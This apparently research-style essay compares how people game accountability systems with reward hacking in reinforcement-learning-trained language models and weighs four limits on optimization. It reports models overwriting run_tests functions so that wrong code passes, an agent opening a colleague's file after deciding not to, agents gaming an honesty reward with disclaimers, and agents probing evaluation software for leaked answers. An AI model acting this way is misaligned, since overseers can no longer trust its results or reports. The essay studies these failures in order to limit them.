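# Limiting optimization so that trained models game their rewards no more than people do

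## People held to account, models trained on rewards, and four limits on optimization

Evaluators usually hold people to account for their work in one of two ways. Under process accountability, they judge how a person reached a decision, whatever the result, while under outcome accountability they judge only the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the psychological research on both, with schoolteachers as one example. A school can judge a teacher on lesson plans and clarity of delivery, or on pupils' test scores. Most real systems combine both kinds of accountability.

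Both kinds of accountability can be gamed, meaning that someone can raise the measured score without doing what the measure is meant to reward. A school held accountable for its methods can put on a show of best practice while its pupils learn little, which sceptics call "cosmetic compliance". A school held accountable for test scores can secretly alter them. According to Patil and colleagues, managers often assume that outcomes are harder to game, and so think outcome accountability is better suited to people they distrust. The gaming rate is the share of people who game a measure, or the share of a model's responses that do so.

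Developers of AI models face a similar choice, because a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers and a grader can look at either part. Outcome-based supervision gives feedback on the final result, and process-based supervision gives it on the reasoning steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* and *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* both apply this distinction to mathematics, where an outcome-based grader checks the final number and a process-based grader reads the working line by line, much as a head teacher might read a lesson plan.

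Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, argued in 2022 for supervising process. Many of the tasks people most want help with, such as forecasting the long-term consequences of vaccines, yield no outcome data in time to train on, but a supervisor can check the reasoning today. Outcome measures also fail to distinguish what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system trained on such a measure will eventually raise it by whatever means are easiest, which may include compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought also expected that developers who had built a system around end-to-end optimization of results would find it hard to go back.

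Developers could train an AI business adviser on returns, so that it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, with time and tools to think, approves in advance. A third option is to have it imitate human decisions and use predicted long-term results only to choose among several that look about equally good. Ought expected most systems to fall somewhere in between.

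Ought concedes that end-to-end training nearly always wins on any single metric, and that computer vision and language processing both moved toward it. Grading the steps also leaves a score to optimize. A model trained on a grader's opinion of its steps can learn to write steps that please the grader, which is cosmetic compliance again. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention a case of this sort in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents. They report that the AI company Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents had learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers. Ought's full proposal is for systems in which people understand the role of every component, which is much harder to achieve than grading written steps.

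### How training comes to favour a cheat

Reinforcement learning is trial and error for a score. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, illustrate it with a household robot that earns points for putting a mug in the sink and loses them for breaking it. For a language model, one common recipe runs like this:

1. The model produces several responses to the same prompt.
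2. A scorer gives each response a number. The scorer may be a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which responses people would prefer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each number.
4. It adjusts the model so that responses above the average become more probable and responses below it less probable, then moves on to the next prompt.

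*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a version of this recipe and describes a problem with it. Designers want to maximize a true reward but have no access to it, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that imperfectly represents what they want. If the household robot's proxy is the amount of visible clutter, the robot can score well by hiding things under tables. When a model games its reward in this way, researchers call it reward hacking.

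Suppose a coding model produces eight responses to a problem that is too hard for it. Seven are honest failures and score 0. The eighth contains only code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers, and it scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheat gets a push of +0.875 and each honest failure gets one of −0.125. A real solution would have received the same push as the cheat. If one in a hundred responses is a cheat, a group of eight contains at least one about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%.

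This can happen without the training program or the model understanding the flaw in the tests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that keeping whatever scores highly is enough to concentrate probability on a scorer's mistakes. In Wahi's example, the model was unchanged, but a revised prompt that adopted an AI judge's favoured vocabulary raised the rate at which a system's explanations passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

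Optimization strength is how far training or selection shifts behaviour towards a higher proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as it increases. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimized language models against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

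People search for ways to cheat less extensively than trained models do, and they have more reasons to hold back. A teacher tempted to cheat will probably think of a few ways to do it, and conscience, effort and the fear of getting caught all discourage trying them. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when reward hacking begins, sampled more than 19.3 million responses across 325 training runs on programming problems, or about 59,000 per run. This kind of training makes every response that scores above its group's average more likely, and cheating doesn't lower the score unless someone has built in a penalty.

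Models sometimes write things that look like conscience. Phan and colleagues report a case in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein as a test of its abilities, and a checking tool had rejected seven attempts. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model decided that it should not look at a colleague's designs because using them would misrepresent what it could do, but its next command opened the colleague's file.

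The contrast between people and models is a bit less sharp because colleagues share loopholes, so a group of teachers searches more widely than any one teacher does. But teachers don't make tens of thousands of attempts, and reinforcement learning can find strategies that no person has tried. Dharna and colleagues retell how the Go program AlphaGo, in a 2016 match, played a 37th move that broke every convention of the game and turned out to be brilliant. A search that can find moves like that can also find equally unconventional exploits.

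### Four limits

Each of the four limits on optimization restricts something different. Three apply to training, and two require a comparison with the model as it was before reward training, which researchers call the reference model.

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from a reference model. It subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the model's KL divergence from the reference model, so a response has to score well enough to offset the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the penalty as the most popular restraint of its kind as of 2026, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some recent recipes leave it out.

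Early stopping limits how long a model trains. Developers end training when a separate check shows that true quality has stopped improving or that gaming has begun. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing the model's answers with those of the model before reward training, and stopping if the reward score keeps rising while the share of comparisons the trained model wins stalls for 200 steps or more. This works only if the comparison catches what the reward misses.

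A step cap is a limit, fixed in advance, on how many reinforcement learning updates the model gets. It requires no running check on quality, but it does require a good estimate of the onset step, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses game the reward. *SimHack* suggests that such estimates do not transfer well between training runs. A model's initial tendency to hack did not alone determine when hacking took off. The training recipe and chance also mattered, and sampling more responses per prompt made hacking start sooner.

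A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution instead of taking the maximum. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. If the trusted distribution consists of things people would do, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls the result "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes quantilization as imitating only the best-scoring human demonstrations. This limits how much any single behaviour can grow, because no action can become more than 1/*q* times as frequent as it was among all the demonstrations. Best-of-*n* is a similar but less cautious method that draws *n* responses from a model and keeps the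 one with the highest proxy reward.

### Why weaker optimization might mean milder gaming

All four limits rest on the hope that stronger optimization leads to worse kinds of gaming, as well as more of it. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out four ways this happens, following a taxonomy that David Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018.

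- Regressional failure comes from an imperfect correlation. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a decent team, but a worse one than their height would lead the coach to expect.
- In causal failure, pushing on the measure does nothing for the goal, because the measure never caused it. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Extremal failure occurs when optimization leaves the range in which measure and goal went together. Longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, and then stop being better at extreme lengths.
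- In adversarial failure, an agent manipulates the measure deliberately.

Demski and Garrabrant add that, roughly speaking, regressional failure tends to appear first as optimization increases, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. The results of Gao and colleagues fit part of that order. Under their assumptions about noise, regressional failure alone would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. The gold score did fall, and they attributed most of the fall to extremal failure. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial failure and warned that the trends they found might not hold once models became capable of it. Models have since become capable of it. Phan and colleagues cite a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that agents probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the solution.

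If the order holds, a limit that keeps optimization weak should leave only the milder failures, but the order may not hold for language models. A teacher who alters test scores commits the adversarial kind after almost no search, because the teacher already understands how the test works. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of cheating, so they may need very little training to cheat. The order may fit best where the optimizer starts without such knowledge.

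### The argument, and what "human range" has to mean

The case for carrying accountability research over to models can now be put in three lines:

1. What psychologists have found about process and outcome accountability holds for agents that game their measures weakly.
2. A KL penalty, early stopping, a step cap or a quantilizer keeps a model's gaming weak.
3. Therefore the findings hold for a model under one of these limits.

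Premise 2 is an empirical claim that could be true of one limit and false of another. Wahi gives a general reason for caution about distance limits. A small shift can put a lot of probability on an exploit that was already close to the starting behaviour. The limits may also overlap. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping early, although they thought the result might be sensitive to training settings.

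Premise 1 has a gap, because the people in the experiments may game weakly but also care what their evaluators think of them. One explanation that Patil and colleagues report is that process accountability calms people, who feel socially safe as long as they can defend their procedure. If process accountability works because of that feeling, a model could game as rarely as a teacher does and still respond differently to accountability.

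So the meaning of "weakly" matters. A model's gaming is within the human range if it is no more frequent than that of people who are held to account, and of the same kinds. Frequency and kind are separate tests, and the argument requires a third.

Frequency is the easiest to measure. It compares how often the model games its rewards with how often accountable people do so on comparable work. On CheatBench, which gives agents an opportunity to cheat in every category of task, Phan and colleagues found overall rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless cheated 62% of the time on mathematical research, and 0% in five of the other nine categories. A model can therefore be within the human range on one kind of work and far outside it on another, so its overall rate doesn't show where it games more than people do.

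Models' exploits can also differ in kind from people's. An employee might open a colleague's submitted work, but it is hard to think of a workplace equivalent for an exploit Carey recounts, in which systems trained to swim in simulated physics obtained free energy from errors in the simulation. An evaluator who knows the usual tricks has some chance of catching the first kind of exploit, but nobody may be looking for the second, so even a low rate of gaming is little reassurance there.

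The most demanding meaning is that a model changes its behaviour as a person would when an evaluator switches from judging results to judging methods. A low gaming rate alone is not evidence of this. Phan and colleagues ran a loosely related test by adding a line to the prompt, either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work. Such reminders could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the request for its own work. The experiment measured how models respond to an instruction, rather than to a change in what the evaluator judges.

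A limit can pass one of these tests and fail another. A quantilizer that samples from human actions can use only exploits that humans use. But it can still make a rare exploit many times more common, and its design doesn't address how its behaviour would change under a different evaluator.

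## What accountability does to people, and how often they game it

Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on accountability for more than four decades, and many of the later ones vary what the evaluator judges while keeping the task the same. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on this research, describes the usual methods. Participants under process accountability learn in advance that they will have to explain how they reached their answers, either in writing or in something like an interview. For outcome accountability, some experimenters ask participants to justify their results, while others evaluate them on their results without asking for an explanation.

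### The laboratory case for judging methods

In these experiments, process accountability has mostly worked better. People often keep funding a failing project because of sunk costs, meaning what they have already put in and cannot recover. In an early study, *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting people to stop. The three that worked best were process accountability, making a bad result less threatening, and setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it.

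Holding managers accountable for their reasoning instead of their results might work because it lets them close a bad project and point to the evidence. A manager judged on results has a reason to keep the project going, since closing it makes the loss official.

Patil and colleagues credit Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) with showing that people under process accountability gave better-calibrated probabilities than people under outcome accountability. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) mention in passing, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, that people in the same experiments who had to explain themselves also took irrelevant information into account more often. This may be because someone who expects questions has a reason to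 show that they looked at everything.

The advantage also seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. In the simple tasks, each clue added its own amount to the answer, as an extra bedroom adds to the price of a house. In the complex tasks, the effect of one clue depended on the others, as with two medicines that are safe separately but dangerous together. Process accountability consistently improved judgments on the simple tasks, but this advantage did not extend to the complex ones.

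De Langhe and colleagues argue that people solve the simple tasks by working out a rule, and that having to explain their judgments makes them more careful about it. People solve the complex tasks by remembering similar cases, and explaining doesn't help them remember. Later researchers describe the result on complex tasks in different ways. Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability raised performance on these tasks, while Hoffmann and colleagues write that accuracy was the same under process and outcome accountability. De Langhe and colleagues' own summary supports only the weaker claim that process accountability loses its advantage on complex tasks.

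Attempts to repeat this research have gone badly. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the sunk-cost finding, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and marks it as failed. The researchers copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They also found no effect with a stronger form of accountability than the original study had used. Another study had reported that accountability reduced loss aversion, the tendency to put extra weight on avoiding losses. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) tested this in two experiments and found that neither process nor outcome accountability made any difference.

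Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea behind de Langhe's result more directly. They asked 144 people in Berlin to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the size of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Each person made 250 practice judgments and learned the right answer after every one. One group also had to justify 20 of those judgments, at unpredictable moments, well enough for a stranger to reproduce the estimate. On a later test with new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 points for people who had justified their judgments and 5.5 for people who had not, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect of justification. A second experiment used a simple additive task, where explaining should have helped, but it didn't there either. Justification changed only people's confidence, which dropped on the judgments they had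 to explain.

This is weaker evidence against process accountability than it may look. Participants in every group earned a bonus for accuracy, so the experiment shows what happens when people already working for results must also explain themselves. It doesn't compare judging people by their methods with judging them by their results.

Sharon and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, made that comparison by pooling nine experiments from seven studies. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means that the two groups' averages differed by about as much as individuals typically differ from their own group's average. Across all nine experiments, people held accountable for outcomes performed better than people held accountable for process by 0.09, which is too little to distinguish from zero. On the six complex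 tasks, the outcome groups performed better by 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.62). On the three simple tasks, the process groups performed better by 0.96 (0.72 to 1.20), which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment.

The pooled results match those of de Langhe and colleagues on simple tasks and go further on complex ones, where outcome accountability was clearly better. But the estimates are less certain than their intervals suggest. Results differed between experiments far more than chance would explain, even within each group of tasks. Two reviewers decided which tasks were complex, and they gave thinking up ideas for a new product the lowest possible complexity score. Sharon and colleagues had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, whose paper lacked the necessary data. Their table of studies also gives the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for a forecasting tournament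 and an unrelated computer simulation, and its rows add up to 1,362 participants, not the 1,080 given in the text. The difference between simple and complex tasks is probably in the right direction, but the figure of 0.96 is too uncertain to rely on.

### Vague standards and signs of respect

Patil and colleagues object to applying the laboratory results to real organizations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability did not know what their evaluator would count as a good method, while people under outcome accountability often did know the standard. Experimenters told them, for instance, that their answers would be compared with a statistical model's predictions. Someone who doesn't know what an evaluator wants has to be ready for any objection, which encourages careful and even-handed thinking. Real employers usually have written procedures, which employees can follow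 without thinking very hard.

Sluga describes older experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that support this. Participants had to take positions on controversial social issues and justify them to an audience. When they knew the audience's views, they shifted their stated positions towards those views to please it. When they did not know, their private notes showed more complex thinking.

Sluga does not think the artificial conditions are a reason to dismiss the experiments, because an organization could adopt a vague standard if it gets better thinking out of people. This is a fair point, but the vagueness would be hard to sustain. A laboratory session lasts about an hour, while an employee who is evaluated every year will work out what the evaluator likes.

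The other objection is that process experiments may show participants more respect. In most of them, participants expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which suggests that the experimenter finds their thinking interesting. In several outcome experiments, nobody talked to the participants at all, and they just received a bonus if they did well. Small changes of wording can send similar signals, since "we ask that you explain" your conclusions is more polite than "you will be required to explain" them. If people think harder for someone who respects them, some of the benefit that researchers credit to process accountability may come from the interview.

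Employers sometimes impose procedures because they don't trust their staff to choose sensible methods. Patil and colleagues expect process accountability to do less good when employees sense that distrust, and they cite a good deal of research in which people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, also object that nearly all the earlier experiments took place in a single session, on stable tasks to which the experimenters already knew the answers. They instead used a tournament in forecasting world events, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, had been sponsoring for several years. Their experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015. The 137 questions included whether Russia would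 annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities, which they could justify in writing and revise until a question closed.

The 1,850 participants were mostly American, male and highly educated. All took a 90-minute forecasting course that taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability or a hybrid that gave the two equal weight. About a third worked alone and the others worked in teams.

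The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from behaviour. Chang and colleagues searched three earlier years of tournament data for habits that went with accuracy and settled on these:

- the number of forecasts a person made per question
- the number of links in their written justifications
- the number of times they clicked on news stories on the tournament site
- the number of comments they wrote and marked as "key", meaning especially useful

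People in teams had a few extra items, such as the length of their forum posts. All the items counted equally, and the lowest scorer received 0 points and the highest 50.

The other 50 points came from raters, who were forecasters in a separate part of the tournament. They rated each written justification from one to five by how much it helped with their own forecasts and how well it applied the course. About eleven raters judged each justification without seeing the writer's name or probability. Chang and colleagues corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or generous.

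Forecasters under process accountability knew roughly how the behaviour half worked, but not which habits it counted or what the formulas were. This probably limited gaming. A forecaster who had known that links earned points could have pasted five into every comment without reading them. The raters would also have been hard to game, since they were not competing with the people they rated and did not know who had written what. Chang and colleagues did not measure how much gaming these precautions prevented. They did discard key comments that contained only text from a drop-down menu. About 60% of those came from a single forecaster, who may have been trying to earn points or may just have been lazy.

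Forecasters under outcome accountability received a Brier score each time one of their questions closed. To calculate it, take the probability that the forecaster gave to each possible answer and subtract the truth, which is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for any other. Then square the differences and add them up. A forecaster who said that an event was 75% likely, and saw it happen, would score

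(0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong answer scores 2, and saying 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is hard to game by claiming more confidence than one has. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 75% likely. Saying 75% gives an expected score of 0.375, because the forecaster expects to score 0.125 three times out of four and 1.125 otherwise. Claiming to be certain would score 0 three times out of four and 2 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Whatever the forecaster believes, reporting it honestly gives the best expected score. Someone could still look good by answering only easy questions, so Chang and colleagues adjusted for difficulty when they compared individuals.

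Their main results were as follows:

| Judged on | Forecasters | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | How often a reader revised a forecast after seeing a justification | Stayed to the end (alone / in teams) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | 619 | 0.28 | 8.2% | 86% / 85% |
| Hybrid | 622 | 0.30 | 9.9% | 82% / 80% |
| Process | 609 | 0.33 | 10.6% | 78% / 81% |

Someone who gave the right answer a probability of 63% on every yes-or-no question would score about 0.28, and someone who gave it 59% would score about 0.33. This difference is real but modest, and it applies to each group's average forecast. Between individuals the gap was only 0.018. It was barely statistically significant, and on a second measure of accuracy it was not significant.

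Individuals under process and outcome accountability did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected something like this because they thought people who answer for results are freer to experiment and so learn more over a season. They had also thought that process accountability might give people an early advantage, but it didn't. More people dropped out of the process group than out of the outcome group, so by the spring random assignment no longer guaranteed that the groups were alike.

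In all three groups, people who reported using the course's techniques more often made better forecasts. The process group had the strongest reason to use those techniques, yet its forecasts were the least accurate. This looks a lot like the causal version of Goodhart's law. In earlier years, updating often and reading widely may have been associated with accuracy partly because people who cared about world events did both. Rewarding those habits produces more of them, but it doesn't make anyone care about world events. Chang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people who have to watch their own methods cling to standard practice, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

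The secrecy may have mattered here too. Forecasters under outcome accountability knew exactly how they were scored because the course had explained it, while those under process accountability knew only part of what they were judged on. Chang and colleagues accept that critics could attribute the result to the simplicity and transparency of outcome scoring, or to a poor choice of guidelines. They had one chance to design each system and do not claim to have tried every reasonable version.

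The one clear benefit of process accountability was that it produced more persuasive explanations. When readers changed a forecast after reading an explanation, the change was an improvement 85% of the time, and it helped about equally whichever group the writer was in.

Chang and colleagues also had a comparison group who answered to nobody, and its averaged forecasts scored 0.41, far worse than any accountable group. This is weak evidence that having some accountability matters much more than which kind, because people joined the comparison group by a different route, without random assignment, and had not taken the course. The missing course probably doesn't explain the difference, since a group of outcome-accountable forecasters who had also skipped it scored 0.27, but the way people joined the group might.

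### Counting cheats

None of these experiments produced a gaming rate. The best estimate comes from Chicago, where Jacob and Levitt (*Rotten Apples*, 2003) looked for teachers and school administrators who had cheated on their pupils' tests. They used every pupil's answer to every question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, for grades 3 to 8, from 1993 to 2000.

They looked for two kinds of evidence. The first was a jump in a class's scores that did not last. If a teacher changes the answers, the pupils haven't learned anything, so their progress should look poor the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, as a number between 0 and 1, and combined two years of ranks like this:

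score = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks in the middle (0.5) both years scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 one year and return to 0.5 the next, which gives about 1.15. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then falls to 0.1 scores about 1.71. In one class that Jacob and Levitt suspected, pupils made 1.7 years' progress in one year and on average went backwards the next.

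The second kind of evidence was odd patterns in the answers. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to fill in the same answers to a run of questions on many pupils' answer sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked whether pupils' answers were unusually alike over the whole test, whether they were much more alike on some questions than on others, and whether pupils were missing easy questions while getting hard ones right.

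Either kind of evidence can have an innocent explanation. Good teachers produce large gains, and students whose teacher spends a month on fractions will answer fraction questions similarly. But the two hardly ever appeared together except in classrooms that had probably cheated, where they did so very often. Jacob and Levitt used this difference to estimate how common cheating was without choosing an arbitrary cutoff. They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year.

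Two tests supported the estimate. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classrooms, their method found little cheating. The Chicago public schools also let them retest some real classes under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating, while the other classes kept their gains.

If anything, the figure is too low. The method is designed to detect altered answers, so it would probably miss a teacher who gave pupils extra time. When Jacob and Levitt altered some answers themselves to test the method, it also missed many moderate cases.

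The 4–5% is the share of classrooms with cheating in a given year, and each of those classrooms may contain dozens of falsified answers. If cheating in one year were independent of cheating in another, it would have occurred in 28–34% of classrooms at least once in eight years. The real share must be lower, because Jacob and Levitt found that cheating tended to recur in the same classrooms. They also found that it clustered in particular schools. A 5% rate is therefore consistent with most teachers never cheating and a few cheating regularly.

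Laboratory experiments on lying measure how much people cheat when nobody can catch them. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 of them. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and higher numbers pay more. The experimenter can't tell whether any one report is true, but can compare the average report with the average expected if everyone were honest. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and making the payoff up to 500 times larger made little difference. This contradicted economists' decades-old assumption that people would lie whenever they gained from it.

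Suppose the die pays its number in dollars. An honest group would average $3.50, and a group that always claimed a six would average $6. People who gave up three-quarters of the possible gain would average a little over $4.10. This figure measures gain per report, not how many people lied. The average would be the same if a quarter of the participants always claimed a six and the rest were honest, or if a larger number each raised their roll a little. Researchers usually express gaming by models as a share of responses. Neither this figure nor the Chicago one is such a share, and comparing them with the model figures is a separate problem.

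The die experiments help explain why the Chicago rate was not higher. Participants had no evaluator to fear and still passed up most of the money. Something other than the risk of getting caught, presumably conscience or self-respect, does much to keep human gaming rare.

### The forms it takes

Altering an answer sheet is an extreme way to game a test. Jacob and Levitt list milder ones that other researchers had documented, such as neglecting untested subjects and placing more pupils in special education. In Chicago, the scores of many special education pupils did not count towards the official results, so moving weak pupils into special education could raise a school's average without anyone falsifying anything.

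*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received a bonus only if earnings were higher than the year before. They learned to produce steady growth by changing the dates of shipments to customers and by paying for services before receiving them. The managers did not invent any sales, but the company as a whole lost money on these practices.

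The all-or-nothing bonus probably made things worse. A manager whose division was about to fall just short could gain the whole bonus by moving one shipment, while one who was far ahead had reason to push some earnings into the following year, when they might be needed. More generally, Jacob and Levitt write that rules with sharp cutoffs may be especially prone to this kind of distortion.

Tetlock and Mellers could easily imagine similar gaming by intelligence analysts. An analysis unit that had to answer for its accuracy could take on more easy questions, or reclassify its mistakes as "almost right" or "just off on timing".

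People also game process accountability, but this is harder to count because it leaves no false record. Tetlock and Mellers describe offices in which checking procedures turn into ritual and colleagues approve each other's work as a favour. Analysts can also spend their effort convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous instead of trying to understand the world. An analyst whose career depends on pleasing a politician may report what the politician already believes, much as the people in Tetlock's experiments drifted towards their audience's views. The 4–5% from Chicago is a rate for one flagrant kind of outcome gaming, and nobody seems to have measured how often people game process accountability.

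An outsider can understand all of these cases at once. Each relies on a weakness that anybody familiar with the job would know about, and most leave traces in records that an auditor could check.

### When the stakes go up

Chicago's cheating rate changed with the pressure on teachers. In 1996 the school system came under new leadership, and test results began to matter much more, especially for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not at all in classrooms with average or better pupils. Both sets of classrooms were in the same city and took the same tests, so it's hard to blame the rise on a general decline in honesty.

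This only seems to conflict with the die experiments, where much larger payoffs made little difference. A teacher in a struggling school had more at stake than money, because the test could affect the school's reputation and the pupils' futures. A teacher could also think of altering a failing child's answers as a kindness, whereas nobody could think of misreporting a die roll that way.

Cheating can be much more common at an individual school than a citywide average suggests. Jacob and Levitt describe Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut. In 1996 the company that marked its tests found up to five times as many erasures on its answer sheets as at other schools in the district, and 89% of the erasures changed a wrong answer to a right one. When the pupils took the test again, their scores were significantly lower.

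The effort cheating takes also mattered. Jacob and Levitt found less cheating in mixed-grade classrooms, where pupils sat two different exams at the same time and a teacher would have had to falsify both. They also found less in classes with many special education or bilingual pupils whose scores did not count, since there was less to gain. A human gaming rate therefore depends on the stakes and the effort involved, and anyone who holds a model to that rate has to specify both.

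## Capped steps and early stopping: coding models that learn to overwrite their tests

In about a hundred training steps, a coding model can go from almost never gaming its tests to gaming them most of the time. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) showed this in *Steering RL Training* with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They gave it medium and hard LeetCode programming problems and rewarded answers that passed the tests.

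The tests were in a function called run_tests. Wong and colleagues told the model in each prompt that a function of this name would evaluate its solution, but not that it could change the function. In Python, a new function replaces an older one of the same name, so if the model's answer included its own run_tests, the grading program ran that one. They counted an answer as gaming if it passed the model's version of the tests but failed the real ones.

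Before training, Qwen3-4B gamed the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. Wong and colleagues then trained it for 200 steps. In every run, gaming answers outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models gamed 79% of the time on a separate set of problems. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but also wrote their own test function. The separate problems used different names for this function than the training problems did, such as verify_answer, so the models had learned something more general than writing a function with one particular name.

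Some of the models' test functions returned without checking anything. Others printed the expected values without comparing them to the answer, or contained wrong test cases that matched the model's wrong solution. Towards the end of some runs, the model also became less likely to solve the problem first.

Two results suggest that Qwen3-4B didn't simply misunderstand what the function was for. Models with the same training but no loophole gamed about 0% of the time. And when Wong and colleagues tried a prompt explaining that run_tests checks the answer and raises an error if any test fails, gaming fell, but only to about 21%, in a single run.

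A dishonest programmer could have thought of all these tricks, but by the end of training the models used them far more often than people do. This was not yet true in the first several dozen steps. A cap of 50 steps would probably have kept these runs nearly free of gaming, though the models would have been less skilled at programming. It is hard to know beforehand that 50 is a good number.

### Why gaming arrives suddenly

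At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 16 problems, or 256 in all. At a gaming rate of 0.09%, that is about one gaming response every four or five steps. Training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so at first there is almost no gaming to reinforce. Each time training reinforces a gaming response, further gaming becomes more likely.

Wong and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It follows the recipe in the first section, but after subtracting the group's average it also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes rare successes count for more. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the result when every reward is either 0 or 1. If a share *p* of responses succeeds, GRPO gives each success a push of

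√((1 − p)/p)

and each failure a push of −√(p/(1 − p)). When half the responses succeed, a success gets a push of 1. When one in a hundred succeeds, it gets a push of almost 10, whether it is a clever solution or a cheat.

An idealized model shows how this affects the speed of the change. Suppose gaming earns 1, everything else earns 0, and training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of gaming, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of gaming.

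1. Gaming responses occur with probability *p*, and each moves the log-odds up by its push times (1 − p). Together they contribute (1 − p) × √(p(1 − p)).
2. The other responses occur with probability 1 − p, and discouraging them also moves the log-odds up. They contribute p × √(p(1 − p)).
3. The two contributions add up to √(p(1 − p)).
4. A small change in the log-odds changes *p* by p(1 − p) times as much.

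Multiplying the last two results gives the growth of the gaming rate, apart from a constant that depends on the learning rate:

growth of p per step ∝ (p(1 − p))^1.5

Adding up the time from a starting rate p₀ to onset, at p = 0.5, gives

time to onset ∝ 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀))

The table applies this to a run that starts at 0.09%, with the constant chosen so that onset comes at step 90.

| Gaming rate | Gaming responses per step | Share of the time to onset that has passed | Step |
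| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09% | 0.23 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.36% | 0.9 | 50% | 45 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 70% | 63 |
| 5% | 13 | 88% | 79 |
| 10% | 26 | 92% | 83 |
| 50% | 128 | 100% | 90 |

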